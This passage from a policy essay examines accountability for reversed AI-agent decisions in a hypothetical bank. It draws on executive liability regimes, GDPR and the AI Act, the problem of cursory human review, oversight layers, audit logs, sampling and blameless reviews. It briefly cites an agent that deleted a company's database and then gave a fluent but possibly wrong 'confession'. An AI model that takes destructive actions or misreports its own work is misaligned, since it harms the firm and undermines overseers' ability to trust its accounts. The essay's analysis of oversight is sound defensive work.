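| Ireland: Senior Executive Accountability Regime (2024), for banks, insurers and some investment firms | Directors and senior executives, each with a written statement of responsibilities | Reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area | Fine of up to €1 million, or a ban |

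Ireland's regime is the closest to the British one. Since 2023, its central bank has also been able to act against individuals for breaking conduct standards, without first proving that they took part in a breach by the firm.

Hong Kong's scheme made firms tell the regulator who was in charge of each area, so that managers could no longer deny responsibility for theirs. It created no new liability. In a 2024 circular, the same regulator classed investment advice from generative AI as high-risk and said it expects a person to check the advice for accuracy before it reaches the client.

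Australia's list of executive responsibilities is the most useful for reversed decisions, because it makes one executive responsible for disputes and another for remediation, which means finding and repaying customers whom the firm has harmed. In the invented bank, the complaints team reversed 40 refusals and the head of operations never heard why. In Australia, a named executive would have had to take reasonable steps over those disputes. Australia's Parliament chose not to fine individuals who fail in this duty, but the firm must cut their deferred bonuses, which may cost them more than the £17,900 that Smith paid.

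In Singapore, the regulator would question the firm first about the same failure. The guidelines leave it to the firm to discipline the manager, and the firm may prefer not to.

### Does personal liability improve controls?

*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) provides the best evidence for Mills's view that personal penalties work where fines on firms don't. It studies banks in New England between 1867 and 1880, when bankers could lose their own money if their bank failed. New laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, so bankers who married after the change had less to lose. Their banks borrowed more, were more likely to keep renewing bad loans, and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of the 1870s.

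Those bankers ran their banks and could reduce the risk themselves, but compliance officers often can't. The New York City Bar Association argues that compliance chiefs answer for the behaviour of people they don't control, on a budget the firm sets, and that charging them doesn't give them more control or a bigger budget. Lee and colleagues found the same accountability-authority asymmetry among bank staff several levels below compliance chiefs. NSCP (2023), the American society for compliance professionals, reports from its surveys that many firms still see compliance as a cost and deny it enough support or authority. It wants regulators to examine that support before they consider charging the officer.

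The British evidence is thin. When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2020, nearly all the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour, but they may have been reluctant to criticise it to their own regulator.

The Bar, however, says that enforcement cases push good compliance chiefs into consulting or legal work, and make those who stay less closely involved in the business, when regulators want the opposite. It gives reasons but no count of departures, and industry associations were among its partners in the proposal. FINRA's ten cases in four years suggest that the risk to any one officer is small. That may not reassure many officers, since Smith lost the right to do his job and people tend to fear a rare disaster more than its odds justify.

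Liability could also lead officers to block useful systems. Suppose analysts wrongly close 3% of alerts and an agent would wrongly close 2%. On 10,000 alerts a month, the analysts would make 300 mistakes and the agent 200. If the compliance chief supports the agent, an investigator may later ask her about its 200 mistakes, but if she objects and the firm keeps its analysts, nobody will ask her about the extra 100. Objecting is therefore safer for her, even though the agent would make fewer mistakes.

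Adoption figures don't suggest that this happens on a large scale. The share of FINRA's member firms that report using generative AI doubled in a year, and most UK financial firms already use some kind of AI, despite stricter British rules. But these figures measure very different things. Most of the uses are also probably low-risk, such as summarising documents, so an officer could approve them all and still refuse to let an agent close alerts.

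Liability almost certainly makes officers write more down. Smith's case gives every reporting officer a strong reason to report staff shortages to the board in writing, and a board that has read such a report can't easily claim it didn't know. The same incentive can produce memos meant mainly to protect their author. An officer who writes that the agent "requires ongoing monitoring" has protected herself without telling anyone that she can recheck only 70 of 300 closures.

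## Which arrangements put responsibility where the control is?

A memo like that protects its author but doesn't lead anyone to check more of the agent's work. Many arrangements that lawmakers and advisers propose for AI agents can fail in the same way, because they change only who is recorded as responsible when someone reverses a decision. To do better, an arrangement has to give the person who answers for the agent more control over it, or make the people who already have that control bear the consequences of its mistakes.

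### Laws that require a human

The usual legal remedy is a human reviewer. In Europe, data protection law (the EU's GDPR and the UK's version of it) and the EU's AI Act require one.

| Rule | Applies from | Who must act | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | May 2018 | The firm making the decision | No solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, unless a contract, a law or the person's explicit consent allows them |
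| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | 5 February 2026 | The firm making the decision | Such decisions are mostly legal, but people must be able to learn about them, respond, reach a human and contest them |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment | The company that builds the system | A design that lets people oversee and stop the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | The same date | The deployer | Overseers with the competence, training, authority and support they need |

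The AI Act's duties for credit assessment were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment delayed them by 16 months, according to the National Law Review. The law firm Cooley notes that the amendment took effect on 27 July. The duties probably wouldn't cover the invented bank's refund agent anyway, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes judging whether people are creditworthy but doesn't mention payment disputes, and it makes an exception for fraud detection.

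The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced a version of Article 22 much like the EU's with new articles. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The legal charity Public Law Project objected, in evidence to Parliament, that people were losing the right not to have a computer make significant decisions about them, and would keep it only for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

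*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by LOTI, London's local-government technology office, and the law firm Shoosmiths, explains that under these rules a human who takes part before a decision is made can stop it from counting as solely automated, and that human review afterwards can be one of the safeguards.

This gives firms an incentive to add cursory human review. If the bank has a reviewer click through every refusal, it can say that its decisions aren't solely automated. The customer then loses the rights specific to solely automated decisions, and the reviewer is exposed to blame.

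Regulators have tried to close this loophole. Article 22A of the UK GDPR treats a decision as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which the Information Commission replaced on 30 September 2026, looked at whether a person could really influence the decision before it took effect, and had the authority, discretion and competence to change it. The ICO said a rubber stamp doesn't count. According to Chambers, it examined about 30 employers' use of recruitment software and found that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions and needed more safeguards. A bank whose reviewers approve refusals in under a minute would probably fail the ICO's test.

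The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), in March, and it will feed into a statutory code. Ministers can also define meaningful involvement by regulation if Parliament approves, so they could specify that a review doesn't count if the reviewer can't change the result.

These laws do put some of the cost on firms. Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22. The laws can also reach suppliers. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores, itself makes an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on its score. The ruling puts a duty on the company that controls the score as well as on the lender whose staff pass on the refusal. The UK regulator's director of technology regulation said in October that AI agents'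 autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance", according to Heaton's *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (2026).

### Can people do the job the law gives them?

Ben Green thinks laws that require human oversight of government algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight expected of them. He argues that the policies make faulty algorithms look safe enough to adopt, and that they let vendors and agencies avoid accountability because a human was supposed to catch the errors.

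Green would put the burden of proof on the organisation. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then get to review and approve that justification.

Firms could test reviewers before an agent goes live. A bank could slip 20 refusals that it knows to be wrong into a week's cases and count how many the reviewer catches. Airport security software similarly adds fake weapons to X-ray images of bags. If the reviewer catches only two of the 20, the bank can't honestly describe the review as a safeguard. It should then change the reviewer's workload or screen, since just warning the reviewer would shift the blame onto them again.

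Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier make a narrower criticism in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). Article 14 requires the company that builds a high-risk system to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that awareness is hard to enforce, and that the bias often comes from the system's design and the setting in which people use it, which the builder controls only in part. They want the technical standards under the Act to draw on research into how people work with AI.

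A reviewer with a daily target of 600 cases may know all about automation bias and still have no time to resist it.

### 45 seconds

A reviewer who clears 600 decisions in a 7.5-hour day without a break has 45 seconds to open each file, read the customer's message, check the payment and decide. Tom Davenport, who co-wrote a book on agents, thinks people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents at once, and in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026) he argues for outlawing large swarms of them.

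Giving each case seven minutes would take 70 hours a day, which would require ten reviewers instead of one. At £28,000 each, the nine extra reviewers would cost £252,000 a year. That is slightly more than the £240,000 the bank repaid after the audit, which it owed its customers anyway, so a bank that counts only its own costs has little reason to hire them.

The bank could instead give its one reviewer 60 cases to read properly and let the other 540 go out unread. This would be more honest. The 540 would clearly be solely automated, so those customers would have the right to be told, to reach a human and to contest the refusal. The reviewer's name would be only on cases the reviewer had read, so the bank couldn't blame the reviewer for the rest.

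### The case for keeping human review

Some reviewers do catch a machine's errors. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania whose staff used a risk score to decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault had made some of the scores wrong. The researchers found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff could check the score against other information about the family.

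That is stronger evidence than an experiment with volunteers reviewing invented files, because these were professionals making real decisions. But it comes from only one office and one tool, and the staff did not have 45 seconds per call.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, defend oversight provided the overseer can recognise a problem and act on it. (Laux, a critic of review, is a co-author.) They warn that a badly designed scheme creates an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means. They propose at least three layers of oversight. One person corrects individual outputs, another watches results over weeks and can retrain or redesign the system, and a third enforces regulations and contracts.

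In the invented bank, almost all the oversight is in the first layer. The reviewer can reject a refusal but can't change the rule that produced it, and the head of operations, who can change the rule, doesn't see individual refusals. Most of the improvement would come from connecting the reviewer with the head of operations, which adding a second reviewer wouldn't do.

### Setting the limits before the agent acts

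When an agent takes dozens of small steps an hour, there may be no sensible point at which to ask for approval. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research leader whose agent sorts her email, drafts replies and arranges meetings. If she approves every step, she might as well do the work herself. If she only looks at monthly totals, she won't notice that the agent has told a journalist something confidential.

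They propose that the person in charge do most of the work before and after the agent acts. Beforehand, she writes down the agent's rules, priorities, and the conditions under which it must stop and ask. A refund agent, for example, might have to pass the case to a person whenever the customer mentions a phone call from the bank. Afterwards, she reads the logs and revises the rules.

Baum and colleagues also say what she then owes. Because she had the chance to take precautions, she must answer for what the agent does even if she wasn't at fault. This is a duty to explain and justify, and it doesn't by itself make her blameworthy. They list four places where the arrangement can break down, and each points to someone different. Applied to the bank, they might look like this:

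- Specification: nobody wrote a rule for victims of callers pretending to be the bank, so the question goes to whoever drew up the rules.
- Translation: the rule existed on paper but whoever configured the agent left it out.
- Compliance: the agent had the rule and departed from it, which makes the vendor's testing relevant.
- Inspection: the logs showed the refusals and nobody read them.

The agent departed from its instructions only in the third case, and the reviewer's approval explains none of the cases. This approach is a more useful way to investigate a reversal than asking who approved the decision. But it is still a philosophical proposal, and no firm seems to have tested whether it reduces errors. It also depends on people thinking of the right rules in advance. The bank would probably have written the rule about phone calls only after the first few victims complained.

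### Naming one owner

In September 2026 MIT Sloan Management Review and the Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of experts whether "responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail". Of the 29 who answered, 72% agreed or strongly agreed, 17% disagreed and 10% were neutral, SmarterArticles reports. Panellist Amit Shah, a software executive, called the autonomous decision maker "a governance fiction" that allows "blame laundering with better vocabulary". Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University strongly disagreed, and Katia Walsh of the investment firm Apollo thought the description might be fine for low-stakes decisions.

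The 72 per cent who agreed were 21 of the 29 people the organisers chose, and the statement can mean several things. Someone could agree because agents have no moral status, or because firms that talk this way stop supervising their agents. The result shows that many specialists dislike the language, but it is not enough to show that any particular arrangement works.

The organisers' advice to name an accountable human for every decision is in tension with their advice to govern the whole system, unless that person is named for the system as a whole. Read literally, the first piece of advice would require a named person for each of the 600 claims an agent refuses in a day, and at the invented bank that person would always be the reviewer. The bank could instead make the head of operations accountable for the agent, because she can change its limits, pause it and hire more reviewers. UK financial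 regulation already works roughly this way, and she could defend herself by showing that she took reasonable steps.

*Responsibility Before Automation* offers good questions to ask about any named owner, including what the person can see, what they can change and "what happens when they say no". It also describes the US government's framework for managing AI risk, which requires the people responsible to have power and training as well as a title. A firm could also ask whose budget pays for redress and repair. If the complaints department pays while the savings go to operations, the owner has little reason to care how many refusals someone later reverses.

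Many firms haven't named an owner for their AI agents. According to Tech Policy Press, only 28% of organisations can reliably link an agent's actions to a human sponsor, and nearly 80% of those using autonomous AI can't trace in real time what it is doing or who is responsible. Nobody appears to have tested whether naming an owner reduces an agent's mistakes. The New England bankers whose own money was at stake did run safer banks, but they also controlled what their banks did.

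### Power to reverse for the people who explain

Letting support workers pause refusals would add a modest amount of review work. If they paused 5% of 600 daily refusals, a reviewer would have 30 extra cases a day, which would take three and a half hours at seven minutes each.

The Pennsylvania hotline is the nearest thing to a test of giving staff more authority, since they could depart from the score if a supervisor agreed. The Taobao experiment can't show what more authority would do, because workers could take over a chat from the agent but had to follow the same procedures. A firm could test this fairly easily by giving a pause button to a randomly chosen half of its support staff and comparing how many of each group's refusals the ombudsman later overturned. It would have to count fraud losses too.

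### Records that the agent doesn't write

After a reversal, asking an agent why it refused a claim is the quickest way to get an explanation. The answer is usually fluent but may be wrong, as with the "confession" of the agent that deleted PocketOS's database. Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026) argue in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* that behaviour that would reveal a person's intentions isn't reliable evidence of an AI agent's intentions. An agent's apology doesn't show that it will behave better next time, so the checks have to come from outside the agent.

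gentic.news describes a framework from Harvard Business Review in which the software around an agent would automatically keep a permanent record of everything the agent reads, decides and does. The framework also puts fixed checks between the agent's output and any real transaction. Those checks move control directly, because a program that blocks a refusal doesn't depend on anyone paying attention.

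The record of the £600 refund should include the facts the agent retrieved, the version of the refund rules it used, what the reviewer's screen showed, how long the file was open and the daily target.

Aviation has long relied on records of this kind. Searchers recovered the flight recorders of Air France 447 from the seabed in 2011, and without them investigators could hardly have known how the stall warning behaved in the final minutes. Keeping such records for AI agents inside firms is still a proposal.

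A firm can still use an automatic record unfairly, as the Post Office did with Horizon's records. To keep its log fair, a firm should store it where neither the vendor nor the manager can edit it, and give a copy to any employee it wants to discipline. The drawback is that a complete log holds a lot of customers' personal data and records the time of every action the reviewer takes.

### Reversal logs and random samples

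The monthly list of reversals that would have alerted the bank's head of operations is a simple reversal log. It works as an early warning only because she can pause the agent. A fuller log would also record which step went wrong.

Errors that nobody challenged don't appear in any log, so firms also need to recheck decisions at random. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has for years checked random samples of benefit claims to estimate how much it overpays and underpays. This method measures errors well but doesn't remove them. Auditors have qualified the department's accounts every year since the late 1980s because of fraud and error in benefits.

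A random sample can also miss a rare mistake that hurts one group badly. Suppose an agent refuses 600 claims a day, or 12,600 in a month of 21 working days, and 50 of those refusals are wrong because the customers were victims of callers pretending to be the bank. A random sample of 400 would contain one or two of the 50 on average, with about a 20% chance of containing none. At 20 minutes per case, checking the sample would also take 133 hours.

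If the log shows a few reversals involving such callers, the bank can recheck only refusals that mention one of them. If there were 200 of those in the month, including all 50 mistakes, rechecking 40 would take about 13 hours and turn up roughly ten errors, enough for the bank to stop the agent from refusing these claims. The bank still needs the random sample because it can reveal problems that no customer has complained about, but using both would be better than making the random sample much larger.

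Auditors and compliance teams routinely use sampling, so it is the best tested of these arrangements, at least as a way to measure errors. There is less evidence that it makes AI agents safer, because that depends on what managers do with the results. Sampling also makes the firm pay to find the people it has wronged, who would otherwise have to discover the errors themselves and appeal.

### Reviews that don't look for a culprit

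MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* argues that when people and AI systems make decisions together, searching for a culprit becomes less relevant. Many software companies already hold "blameless" reviews after outages, in which engineers describe what they did without fear of punishment. The companies do this because the person who clicked "approve" knows best why that seemed sensible at the time, and won't explain it if they could lose their job for doing so.

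The best evidence comes from Danish aviation. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that let pilots and air traffic controllers report their own mistakes in confidence without punishment, unless they had been grossly negligent. In the first year Danish air traffic controllers filed more than 900 reports, up from about 15 the year before. More reports don't prove that flying became safer, but the authorities could hardly have fixed problems they didn't know about. No comparable trial seems to exist for reversed AI decisions.

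When a no-blame review finds that "the process" failed, the executive who designed the process may avoid responsibility as easily as the human reviewer. Leaving out names may not prevent blame either, since Amazon named no engineer after its December outage but still implied that one was at fault by citing "user error". The review should therefore record who had the power to change each thing that went wrong, even if nobody is punished.

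It also can't replace the legal process. The bank still owes the refund, and the regulator can still ask whether the head of operations took reasonable steps. Aviation keeps the safety investigation separate from any prosecution and forbids the investigators to apportion blame. A bank could similarly keep its incident reviews out of disciplinary files, except in cases of dishonesty or gross negligence.

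In the invented bank, the reviewer could then report that 45 seconds isn't long enough to open a customer's file. The report would be useful only if it went to someone who could lower the daily target. If it had to go to the manager who set the target and decided the reviewer's bonus, the reviewer would probably keep quiet and go on approving.
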